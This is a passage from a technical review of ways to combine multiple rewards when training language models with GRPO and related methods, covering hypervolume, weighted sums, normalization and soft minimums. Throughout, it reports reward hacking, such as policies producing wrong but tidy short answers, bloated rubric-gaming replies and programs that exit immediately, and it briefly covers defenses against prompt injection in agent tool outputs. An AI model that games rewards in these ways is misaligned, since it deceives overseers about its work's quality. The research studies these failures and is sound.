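Evolutionary algorithms also use indicators, formulas that turn score vectors into one number without an explicit weighted sum. The best known is hypervolume, which for a single response and a reference point of zero is the product of the scores. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) uses hypervolume as the reward in GRPO to train a model on the coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance of its summaries. When two responses have the same average score, the more balanced one has the larger hypervolume.

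Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IB-GRPO*, argue that differences in hypervolume become too small to learn from when the responses are very similar. They use an indicator that compares two responses at a time:

$$I(r_j, r_i) = \max_m\,(r_{i,m} - r_{j,m}).$$

This is the amount one would have to add to every score of response *j* for it to match or beat response *i* on all of them. The fitness of response *i* is then

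$$F_i = -\sum_{j \ne i} \exp\bigl(-I(r_j, r_i)/\kappa\bigr),$$

with κ = 0.05, and GRPO's usual formula turns fitness into advantages.

The two indicators treat specialists very differently. The table shows both for the earlier answers G, B, S and C, along with their scores for correctness, brevity and format. S and C are short and tidy but wrong.

| Answer | Scores | Product | Advantage from product | Advantage from IB-GRPO |
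|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.343 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.180 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| S | 0.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.100 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| C | 0.1, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.080 | −0.9 | +0.4 |

The product ranks both useless answers below every other answer except V. V is long but correct, yet its scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7 give it the lowest product of all, 0.063. With IB-GRPO's formula, S does as well as G, because a response that is far ahead of the others on one reward has a large indicator value in every comparison, so its penalties are close to zero however bad its other scores are. B gets a heavy penalty because G is slightly better on everything. Even C, which S dominates, gets a positive advantage.

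In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model learned despite this weakness. They trained it to recommend sequences of topics to students, with rewards for learning, suitable difficulty, length and variety. On one data set, with 20 steps per sequence, simulated students gained 77% of the possible improvement in test scores, compared with 57% for the best alternative. Degenerate specialists exist in this task, since random sequences are varied but teach very little. But the model had first learned to imitate good sequences, so it may rarely have produced random-looking ones during reinforcement learning.

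Hypervolume can also measure how much a new response adds to an existing set, but this favors specialists again. If the set already contains G, adding S increases the hypervolume by 0.051, while adding B leaves it unchanged because G dominates B. *Multi-Objective Generative Optimization via Expected Hypervolume Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a reward of this type. This reward is large for high-scoring candidates whose trade-offs the model's current samples are unlikely to cover, so it changes as the model improves.

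Such a reward makes sense if the user wants a set of options. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Takeshita, Uebayashi et al., 2026) trained models to write several circuit designs for the same specification, so that an engineer could choose between low power, short delay and small area. The model takes its earlier designs as input and writes another. A design that fails its functional tests gets no reward, and one that passes gets 1 plus the hypervolume it adds, up to a maximum of 3. If designs didn't have to pass the tests, a tiny circuit that does nothing useful could earn a large reward for its small area.

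With the new reward, the first of two models covered 32.4% of the hypervolume of the best designs found by any method after ten designs per problem, compared with 21.6% when the same procedure used a fixed combination of power, delay and area as the reward. For the second model, the figures were 43.2% and 32.0%. Models trained on the fixed combination often wrote the same circuit again, since a copy earned the full reward. The new reward gives a copy only the 1 for passing, because a copy adds no hypervolume. These results come from 45 test problems on a single benchmark.

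*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a paper on image generation, also filters first, but it removes rewards instead of responses. It drops the reward models that are easy to exploit, then optimizes along the Pareto front of the remaining ones.

Another use of hypervolume is to reward the policy's overall progress. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) multiplies the rewards by a larger number when the latest version of the policy extends the front formed by earlier versions. The multiplier never falls below 0.5, because rewards of zero led to longer responses and lower accuracy. ParetoPO's initial training uses a smoothed version of this multiplier. In the published algorithm, every response in a training step has the same multiplier, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it. The multiplier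 can therefore make a real difference only if the training code omits that division. Using fixed weights instead lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 0.9 points, which may be chance variation between runs.

### Keeping several policies

A developer who doesn't want to settle on a trade-off before training can keep several policies. Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, start from one model and fine-tune a separate copy on each reward. The developer then blends the copies by averaging their parameters. With two rewards, the blend is

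$$\theta(\lambda) = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2,$$

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two copies. Trying a new value of λ requires no further training. MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimization), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, instead trains a policy for each chosen set of weights, using pairs of responses that people or models have compared.

In both methods, each end point depends on a single reward. If that reward is brevity, the policy learns to write as little as possible, and only the penalty for drifting from the reference model limits this. The policy may well be a true extreme of the Pareto front, and it does little harm if nobody picks it. In a rewarded soup, however, its parameters also go into every blend, so the developer needs to test the blends for wrong answers.

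Another way to keep several candidates is to search over an agent's written instructions, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) runs a separate search for each user request. It rewrites the instructions in much the same way as GEPA, but its scores measure three different goals: completing the task, using tools properly, and not following malicious text hidden in what the tools return.

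The search makes seven attempts at each request. The first uses the default instructions. Two rounds of three attempts follow, and each attempt in a round uses new instructions aimed at a different goal. MOAE keeps an archive of the non-dominated attempts and picks parents from it, which are the starting points for further attempts. To improve tool use or safety, it considers only parents whose task score is within 0.02 of the best in the archive. This prevents an attempt that is safe because it does almost nothing from becoming a parent.

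MOAE uses a separate rule to make the final choice. It discards attempts with a lower task score or a higher safety risk than the first attempt, then picks the remaining attempt with the best tool use, breaking ties by safety and task score. The table shows average results for Gemma-4-31B on 180 travel-planning requests.

| Attempt chosen for each request | Task score | Tool-use score | Safety risk |
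|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0.748 | 0.962 | 0.304 |
| Highest task score | 0.871 | 0.983 | 0.247 |
| Lowest safety risk | 0.650 | 0.913 | 0.063 |
| MOAE's rule | 0.844 | 0.974 | 0.208 |

The safest attempts are specialists that complete less of the task than the first attempt did. MOAE can keep them in the archive because its final rule rejects any attempt with a lower task score than the first.

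The archive itself made only a modest difference. With it, 13.9% of requests had at least one attempt that improved on the first in all three respects, compared with 8.9% without it. The average gain in task score was 0.096 with the archive and 0.087 without. Jiang and colleagues note that several confidence intervals in their comparison of search methods overlap. The search also used about 397,000 tokens per request, compared with 57,000 for a single attempt. Since the same evaluator writes the feedback and scores the attempts, the search could learn to exploit it. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues rescored the attempts with an evaluator not used in the search, and the final choice was the same for 86% of requests.

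## Averaging rewards that measure different things

Most developers who train a language model on several rewards don't use Pareto ranks. They give each reward a fixed weight and add up the results:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_m r_m.$$

A plain average of *m* rewards is a weighted sum in which every weight is 1/*m*. A weighted sum can compare any two responses because the weights act as exchange rates between rewards. If correctness has twice the weight of brevity, losing 0.1 on correctness raises the total as long as the response gains more than 0.2 on brevity. The rate is the same for good answers and useless ones, so enough brevity and good formatting can make up for a wrong answer.

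With equal weights, the decent answer G and the short, tidy but wrong answer S tie at 0.7. If the weights add up to 1, G's total is always 0.7, while S's is 1 − 0.9*w*, where *w* is the weight on correctness. S wins whenever *w* is below a third. Raising *w* to 0.5 lowers S's total to 0.55, so G wins. But a policy can produce far more than two answers, and training moves it towards whichever attainable answer has the largest total. Which answer that is depends on how the rewards trade off against each other.

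### The shape of the trade-off curve

Suppose there are two rewards, and the best attainable combinations lie on the curve

$$r_1^p + r_2^p = 1.$$

The number *p* sets the shape of the curve. The table compares the balanced point with the two ends, (1, 0) and (0, 1), when both weights are 1.

| *p* | Shape | Balanced point | Total at the balanced point | Total at either end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
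| 2 | bulges outwards | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1 |
| 1 | straight line | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | sags towards (0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 1 |

For *p* = 2, changing the weights gradually moves the selected point. Equal weights select the balanced point, weights of 2 and 1 select (0.89, 0.45), and weights of 4 and 1 select (0.97, 0.24). For *p* = 1/2, the sum picks (1, 0) if the first weight is larger and (0, 1) if the second is larger, and no weights select anything in between.

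The trade-off curve between correctness and brevity could plausibly bulge outwards or inwards. On an easy question, a policy can cut padding and lose almost no correctness, so the curve bulges outwards. On a hard question, a solution that stops halfway is usually wrong and still fairly long, so compromises score badly on both rewards and the curve bulges inwards. The same weights can then produce good short answers to easy questions and useless ones to hard questions.

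Requiring Pareto optimality does not rule out the useless end of the curve, which is Pareto-optimal for all three values of *p*. Geoffrion's result on weighted sums implies that any point that maximizes a sum with positive weights is also Pareto-optimal.

A policy can also mix the two ends, since it samples its responses at random. If *p* = 1/2 and the policy produces each end half the time, its average rewards are 0.5 and 0.5, twice those of the balanced point. On a plot of average rewards this looks like a good compromise, although every response is a specialist.

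### A total that rose while accuracy fell

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, caught a policy in the middle of such a failure. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 maths problems, sampling eight responses per problem with a limit of 3,000 tokens. Each response had three rewards with equal weights:

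- Accuracy was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
- Format was 1 if the response consisted of a reasoning block followed by an answer block and nothing else.
- Length was 1 for up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000.

Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together gained about 0.70, about four times the loss in accuracy. Responses that were wrong but well formatted and short, with the profile (0, 1, 1), soon dominated, and the average response length dropped sharply.

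A response could use 2,800 tokens and still earn the full length reward, but one that ran into the 3,000-token limit usually lost the format reward too, because it never closed its answer block. Both rewards therefore largely measured whether the response finished in time, and together they had two thirds of the total weight. In the final model, their average scores on the test problems were 94.4 and 94.2.

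GRPO then makes recovery difficult because it learns from differences within a group, and there are no differences when every response has the profile (0, 1, 1). If all problems were equally hard, a group of eight would contain at least one correct response 91% of the time at step 35, but only 53% at step 40.

Yuan and colleagues tested the models on the MATH-500, AMC and AIME benchmarks. The table shows the averages over the three, including those for AMRP (Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection), their method for adjusting the weights during training.

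| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with fixed weights reduced the model's accuracy by a third. Yet this model scores higher than the AMRP model on the average of all three criteria, so an evaluation that averages scores the way the training reward does hides the failure. An earlier adaptive method had the highest average, 80.7, but its accuracy was 51.2%, also below that of the untrained model.

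The fixed-weight model seems to have failed in two different ways. On MATH-500, the easiest benchmark, the AMRP model was better even by the average of all three criteria, at 90.8 compared with 88.4, so the fixed-weight model had got stuck at a point that was poor by its own training objective. On AIME, the hardest, the fixed-weight model's accuracy was only 6.8%, but its average was 64.6, compared with 38.8 for AMRP, so it was doing what the weights rewarded.

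Fixed weights don't always fail. They raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy from only 8.5% to 15.9%, while AMRP raised it to 18.6%. When the three rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores from a single reward model, they mostly rose together, and fixed weights did nearly as well as AMRP. The rewards conflicted again when models had to answer questions with citations. On the ELI5 data set, fixed weights raised Llama-3.1-8B's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness from 21.7 to 14.8. In another example, a model's documents contained the answer, "Rob Davies", and the model cited the right document but described a government department without giving the name.

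A sum can also reward answers for being too long. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines training on rubrics, which are checklists whose items a judge model marks one by one. After Qwen3-4B was trained on a weighted sum of such items, its rubric score on medical questions rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Giving credit only when whole groups of related items were satisfied, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the drop on the physicians' criteria, so summing the items was at least part of the cause.

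### Changing the weights

Giving the important reward more weight can recover some of the lost accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues used fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each other reward, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 45.9%, still ten points below the untrained model's. Between steps 35 and 40 of the run, the total reward would have fallen only if the accuracy reward had more than four times the weight of each other reward.

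Experiments with other models give similar results. *GDPO* reports training DeepSeek-R1-7B with rewards for correctness and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Li and colleagues prove that rules treating all rewards alike favour the easier one. In their experiments, a lower weight on the easier reward delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. Some of their models learned to earn a reward for speed by writing programs that exit immediately.

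GRPO can cancel a reward's weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose every response to a hard question is wrong, so the responses differ only in format. If one of four responses gets 0.01 for its format and the others get 0, the advantages are the same as if it had received 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this effect in agents that received a small extra reward at every step. Changing the size of that reward over a tenfold range made no clear difference to the advantages, and training collapsed each time.

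AMRP changes the weights as training proceeds. For each reward *i*, it keeps running estimates of the mean μ_*i*, the standard deviation σ_*i* and the latest change in the mean, Δ_*i*. With the default settings for maths, it calculates

$$S_i = \mathrm{softplus}\bigl(5(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\bigr), \quad V_i = 1 + \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + 0.001}, \quad P_i = \mathrm{softplus}(-5\Delta_i),$$

where softplus(*z*) = ln(1 + e^*z*) and μ̄ is the average of the means. *S* is large for a reward that lags behind the others, *V* for one that varies a lot relative to its mean, and *P* for one that is falling. The new weight is proportional to the product of all three:

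$$w_i = m\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}.$$

At step 40, the mean rewards were 0.09 for accuracy and about 0.94 each for formatting and length. The shortfall factor *S* alone would give accuracy a weight of about 2.6 and the others about 0.2 each. A correct response with bad formatting and excessive length would score 2.6, and a wrong response with profile (0, 1, 1) would score 0.4, compared with 1 and 2 under equal weights.

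The improvement over fixed weights is large, but the improvement over the untrained model is less certain. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 86.4% to 86.6%, a difference of one problem out of 500. The rest of the gain came from AMC and AIME, which have only 83 and 30 distinct problems. The results also come from single runs. Yuan and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings. The default was the best, and two left the model slightly less accurate than before training.

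AMRP also doesn't account for how much each reward matters. It worked here because accuracy was both the most important reward and the one that lagged. If a minor reward were hard to satisfy, the method would give that one more weight instead. A developer can add fixed priorities to the formula, but in this experiment that made little difference, giving an accuracy of 60.2%.

### Putting the rewards on the same scale

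Rewards that vary more have more influence on GRPO. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves this for large groups. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward *i* and the final advantage is σ_*i*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second.

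Their method, MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward within the group before adding them up:

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{r_{ij} - \mathrm{mean}(r_i)}{\mathrm{std}(r_i)},$$

where *r_ij* is reward *i* for response *j*. Both correlations in the example become 0.71. Multiplying a reward by ten no longer changes anything.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Llama-3.2-3B trained with ordinary GRPO often stopped writing Chinese, because text in other languages scored well on readability. They then added a large penalty for text in the wrong language. The win rates come from GPT-4o-mini, which compared each model's translations with those of the untrained model.

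| Training | Not in Chinese | Win rate | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50% | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Normalization prevented most of the damage, but so did repairing the faulty reward, after which the two methods differed little.

GDPO normalizes each reward in the same way and then rescales the advantages across the whole batch. It also preserves information that GRPO loses. When two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards and one response fails both, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it passes one or both, while GDPO gives it twice as much for passing both. On a tool-use benchmark, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's accuracy was 29.8% before training,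 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. Its share of overlong answers fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO.

With either method, a high score on one reward can still make up for a low score on another. The table applies both formulas to the earlier answers G, B, S and C. Answers S and C are short but wrong.

| Answer | Correctness, brevity, format | Advantage, GRPO on the sum | Advantage, MO-GRPO |
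|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| S | 0.1, 1.0, 1.0 | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| C | 0.1, 1.0, 0.8 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

Normalization makes things worse here. Correctness varies the most in this group, so dividing by the standard deviation reduces its influence, and both wrong answers then score higher than G. Normalization weakens a dominant reward whether or not that reward is important. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence is a poor choice when rewards differ in importance, as safety and style do.

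A developer can restore the priority by applying weights *after* the normalization, where GRPO's division can't cancel them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to do this in the training library TRL, with weights of 1 for correctness and 0.5 for format. In the example, G overtakes S once correctness has about 1.6 times the weight of each of the other rewards. But that threshold depends on the spread of scores in the group, which varies by question.

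Normalization can also turn trivial differences into strong signals. If all the responses score between 0.70 and 0.71 on readability, normalization stretches that range to the same size as the difference between right and wrong answers. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the noise in GRPO's updates grows as the spread of rewards within a group shrinks. Estimating each reward's mean and spread once, before training, avoids this stretching. This worked nearly as well as MO-GRPO in a translation test, but the estimates may not fit other kinds of text.

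The evidence from larger tests is mixed. In Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment, accuracy fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% with GRPO, but only to 52.5% with equally weighted GDPO. In Li and colleagues' experiments, MO-GRPO collapsed in much the same way as a plain sum.

### Skipping responses with conflicting rewards

GD²PO starts from the separate advantages of GDPO and skips the responses on which they conflict. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, propose two rules. The hard rule, on which GPDPO builds, skips every response whose advantages differ in sign. The softer rule measures how much of the signal survives the addition:

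$$\mathrm{SNR}_j = \frac{\bigl|\sum_i w_i A_{ij}\bigr|}{\sum_i |w_i A_{ij}|}.$$

Here *A_ij* is response *j*'s normalized advantage on reward *i*. The ratio is 1 when all the rewards agree and 0 when they cancel out. The method skips responses whose ratio is at or below a threshold, and reduces the update for each question in proportion to the share of responses it skipped.

For the four answers above, the ratios are 0.09 for G, 0.53 for B, 0.41 for S and 0.12 for C. With a threshold of 0.5, training would discourage B and ignore the other three. This removes the large reward for S but also the encouragement for G. The hard rule would skip all four answers.

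The filter fails when every response in a group is wrong, which is when a shortcut is most dangerous. All the responses then have an advantage of zero on correctness, which GD²PO treats as neutral. A short, tidy response therefore has no conflict between its advantages, and training reinforces it in full.

Liu and colleagues report modest gains. They tested three models on the tool-use benchmark API-Bank, with one reward for correctness and another for longer reasoning. The hard rule's accuracy was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points higher than the better of GRPO and GDPO. Its standard deviations over five runs were between 1.6 and 5 points, so these differences could be due to chance, although all three favor the hard rule. With three rewards, the softer rule had the highest accuracy for all three models. In training for helpfulness and harmlessness, Qwen2.5-7B's average reward was 5.70 with the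 hard rule, 5.60 with GDPO and 5.43 with GRPO.

### Detecting when one dimension takes over

For open-ended questions, developers often have only people's overall preferences, not separate rewards. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a preference model that compares responses along several learned dimensions. The researchers find that three dimensions work best for their data, and that these roughly capture helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. Their method, GPRL, scores each response against the rest of its group on every dimension, normalizes each dimension's scores separately, and adds them with weights that depend on the prompt.

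They prove that a policy which improves one dimension at the expense of the others gets a lower total if its weighted losses exceed its weighted gain. That is true of any weighted sum, so compensation remains possible. The more distinctive part of GPRL is a monitor that watches for it. The monitor calculates each dimension's share α_*l* of the total variance between responses, before normalization, and compares the shares at step *t* with those at the start:

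$$D(t) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(t)} \ln \frac{\alpha_l^{(t)}}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}.$$

If *D* exceeds a threshold, a controller calculates a multiplier (α_*l*^(0)/α_*l*^(*t*))^γ for each dimension, rescales the multipliers to average 1, and applies them to the weights. It also increases the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Suppose the three shares α_*l* were equal at first and are now 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Then *D* is 0.46, and with γ = 0.5 the rescaled multipliers are 0.45, 1.27 and 1.27.

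Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, after correcting for length.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO with an ordinary reward model | 41.9% |
| GPRL with one dimension | 44.2% |
| GPRL with three dimensions, no controller | 52.8% |
| GPRL with three dimensions and the controller | 56.5% |

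The full method's answers were also 15% shorter than GRPO's. Most of the gain came from using several dimensions. The controller made almost no difference in the first epoch, but by the fifth, runs with it scored 8.7 points higher because the runs without it had deteriorated. With a very low threshold, the controller did more harm than good. Some concentration on one dimension is normal learning, and the monitor can't distinguish it from an exploit. GPRL also can't protect a quality that the preference model hasn't learned. The experiments cover only one starting model and one set of preference data.

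### Signs of failure

Plotting every reward separately is the easiest check. In Yuan and colleagues' run, a plot of the total alone would have shown rapid progress. A short dip in correctness isn't conclusive evidence of a problem, though. When DeepSeek-R1-1.5B trained with GDPO, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell, and then correctness recovered. A fall in correctness that continues after the easy rewards have levelled off is more worrying.

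Plotting each reward separately can still hide a mix of specialists. If accuracy and brevity both average 0.5, half of the responses may satisfy both rewards, or half may satisfy only accuracy and the other half only brevity. Counting the responses with each combination of rewards distinguishes the two cases. For maths, Yuan and colleagues track the share of responses with the profile (0, 1, 1). With continuous rewards, a developer could count the responses that score below 0.2 on correctness and above 0.8 on everything else. Liu and colleagues' conflict ratio, the share of responses with both positive and negative advantages, is less reliable for this purpose because it falls both when the policy learns to satisfy all the rewards and when every response takes the same shortcut.

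A change in response length in either direction can be a warning sign, since length collapsed in the maths runs and quadrupled in the medical ones. The maximum length matters as well as the average. In GRPO training of DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the maximum in each batch began to rise sharply after about 400 steps, while the average length reward was still almost perfect. But length is often only a symptom, and shortening the medical answers by 42% did not change their score on the physicians' criteria.

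A developer can also look for the problem before training by editing some of the untrained model's answers and scoring them again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes such a test on 300 medical cases. Mentioning a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

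## Training on the lowest reward, or close to it

With a weighted sum, brevity and good formatting can make up for a wrong answer. A developer can rule this out by training on each response's lowest reward:

$$R = \min(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_m).$$

The useless answer S, which scores 0.1 on correctness and 1.0 on brevity and format, now gets 0.1, while the decent answer G gets 0.7. Improving brevity or format can't raise S's combined reward.

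But the minimum uses only one of the rewards. An answer with 0.1 on everything ties with S, and so does V, the long, correct answer with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7. A soft minimum gives the lowest reward the most influence but still counts the others:

$$R_k = -\frac{1}{k}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-k r_i}\right).$$

This approaches the mean as *k* approaches 0 and the minimum as *k* grows. For S with *k* = 2, the average of e^(−0.2), e^(−2) and e^(−2) is about 0.363, which gives a soft minimum of 0.51.

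| Answer | Correctness, brevity, format | Mean | Soft minimum, *k* = 2 | Soft minimum, *k* = 10 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| S | 0.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| V | 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Both rules remove S, but they penalize V at least as heavily, because they give verbosity the same weight as a wrong answer.

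When *k* is small or the rewards are close together, the soft minimum is roughly the mean minus a penalty for uneven rewards:

$$R_k \approx \text{mean} - \frac{k}{2}\,\text{variance}.$$

The variance of S's three scores is 0.18, so the approximation gives 0.52 for *k* = 2. For *k* = 10 it gives −0.2, which is below S's lowest score. Training on the variance penalty itself can also punish an improvement. With a penalty of one times the variance, three rewards of 0 give a total of 0, while rewards of 0, 0 and 3 give −1, although the second response dominates the first. The soft minimum doesn't have this problem, because raising any reward always raises it.

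### Each response or the average over responses

A developer can take the minimum within each response and then average over responses, or average each reward first and then take the minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min_i r_i(x,y)\bigr] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_i\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_i(x,y)\bigr].$$

These can rank policies in opposite orders, even though they look similar. The table compares the earlier mixture of two specialists with a policy that always gives balanced answers.

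| Policy | Average rewards | Average of the minimum | Minimum of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Taking the minimum reward within each response penalizes every specialist response, but taking the minimum of the average rewards makes the mixture of specialists score twice as high as the balanced policy.

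Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the first approach expected scalarised returns and the second scalarised expected returns. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), the second is more common in that field, but the right choice depends on how people will use the policy. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment that trades off a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot a question usually cares about the answer they get, not the average answer. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a policy that averages 50% more of each reward than its rival, yet scores zero in every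 episode once the rewards are combined.

*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third option for agents that act over many steps, which is to combine the rewards at every step. This treats each step as a separate trade-off, so it would punish an agent for working slowly at one step even if the agent saved time at the next.

The minimum of the averages prevents a complete collapse into one kind of specialist. A policy that always produced S would have an average correctness of 0.1, so its total reward would be 0.1. But the minimum of the averages can miss a mixture of specialists. Logging the average of the minimum as well during training reveals such a mixture, because it will be far below the minimum of the averages.

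### Protecting the worst-off group

The best-known method of this kind for language models uses the minimum of averages, with rewards that represent different people's preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that a single reward model mostly learns the majority's preferences. A reward model trained on two equally large groups of simulated users predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

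Their method sorts users into groups and trains a reward model *r_u* for each group *u*. The policy then maximizes

$$\min_u\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_u(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy on that group's reward alone. The update therefore reinforces responses that this group likes, however much the other groups dislike them. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) rewrites the objective as a weighted sum of average rewards, using whichever weights make the total lowest. For any given weights, a response's high reward from one group can still make up for its low reward from another.

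Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing the users and judging the results. For one pair of groups, the trained model beat the original 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. Training with a single reward model instead gave 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were equally large, and 55.1% and 45.1% when the first was ten times as large. The second group clearly did better with the method, though the test used only 50 prompts.

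Averaging before taking the minimum also makes sense when each prompt belongs to one task, since an answer to a maths question has no score for coding. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) averages the reward within each task and maximizes the lowest of these averages by shifting weight to tasks that are below the current weighted average.

It is less obviously suitable when every response has every reward. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compares nine existing methods for combining rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness in maths. One, smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, works as a soft minimum of the average rewards. At each step, it raises the logarithm of each reward's weight in proportion to the gap between that reward's best value so far and its current average. With the paper's settings, if accuracy averages 0.4 and clarity 0.95,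 the ratio of accuracy's weight to clarity's grows about 16-fold over 50 steps.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method ended with an accuracy of 0.44 in a single run, compared with an average of 0.36 over three runs for equal weights. But accuracy had fallen by at least 0.10 from its peak. The responses were three to four times as long as those from COVER, Lu and Jiang's own method, which reached an accuracy of 0.42. One would expect this if accuracy received most of the weight, leaving little for conciseness.

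### RVPO

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) at Apple tested a soft minimum in *RVPO* (Reward-Variance Policy Optimization). RVPO first standardizes each reward within the group, as *GDPO* does, but then takes the soft minimum of each response's standardized rewards instead of their mean.

In the main experiment, Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 20,000 medical prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric of 5 to 17 criteria, and GPT-4o-mini marked each criterion as met or not met. Training ran for 300 steps, with 16 responses sampled per prompt. During training, *k* rose from 0.5 to 2, so training began close to the mean and moved towards the minimum. They ran every method five times at each model size and tested the models every 50 steps on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions with separate rubrics. The table gives the average score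 at each run's best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Training reward | 3B best | 3B final | 7B best | 7B final | 14B best | 14B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall grade from the judge | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| Mean of standardized rewards (GDPO) | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
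| Minimum | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.172 | 0.023 | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| Soft minimum | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

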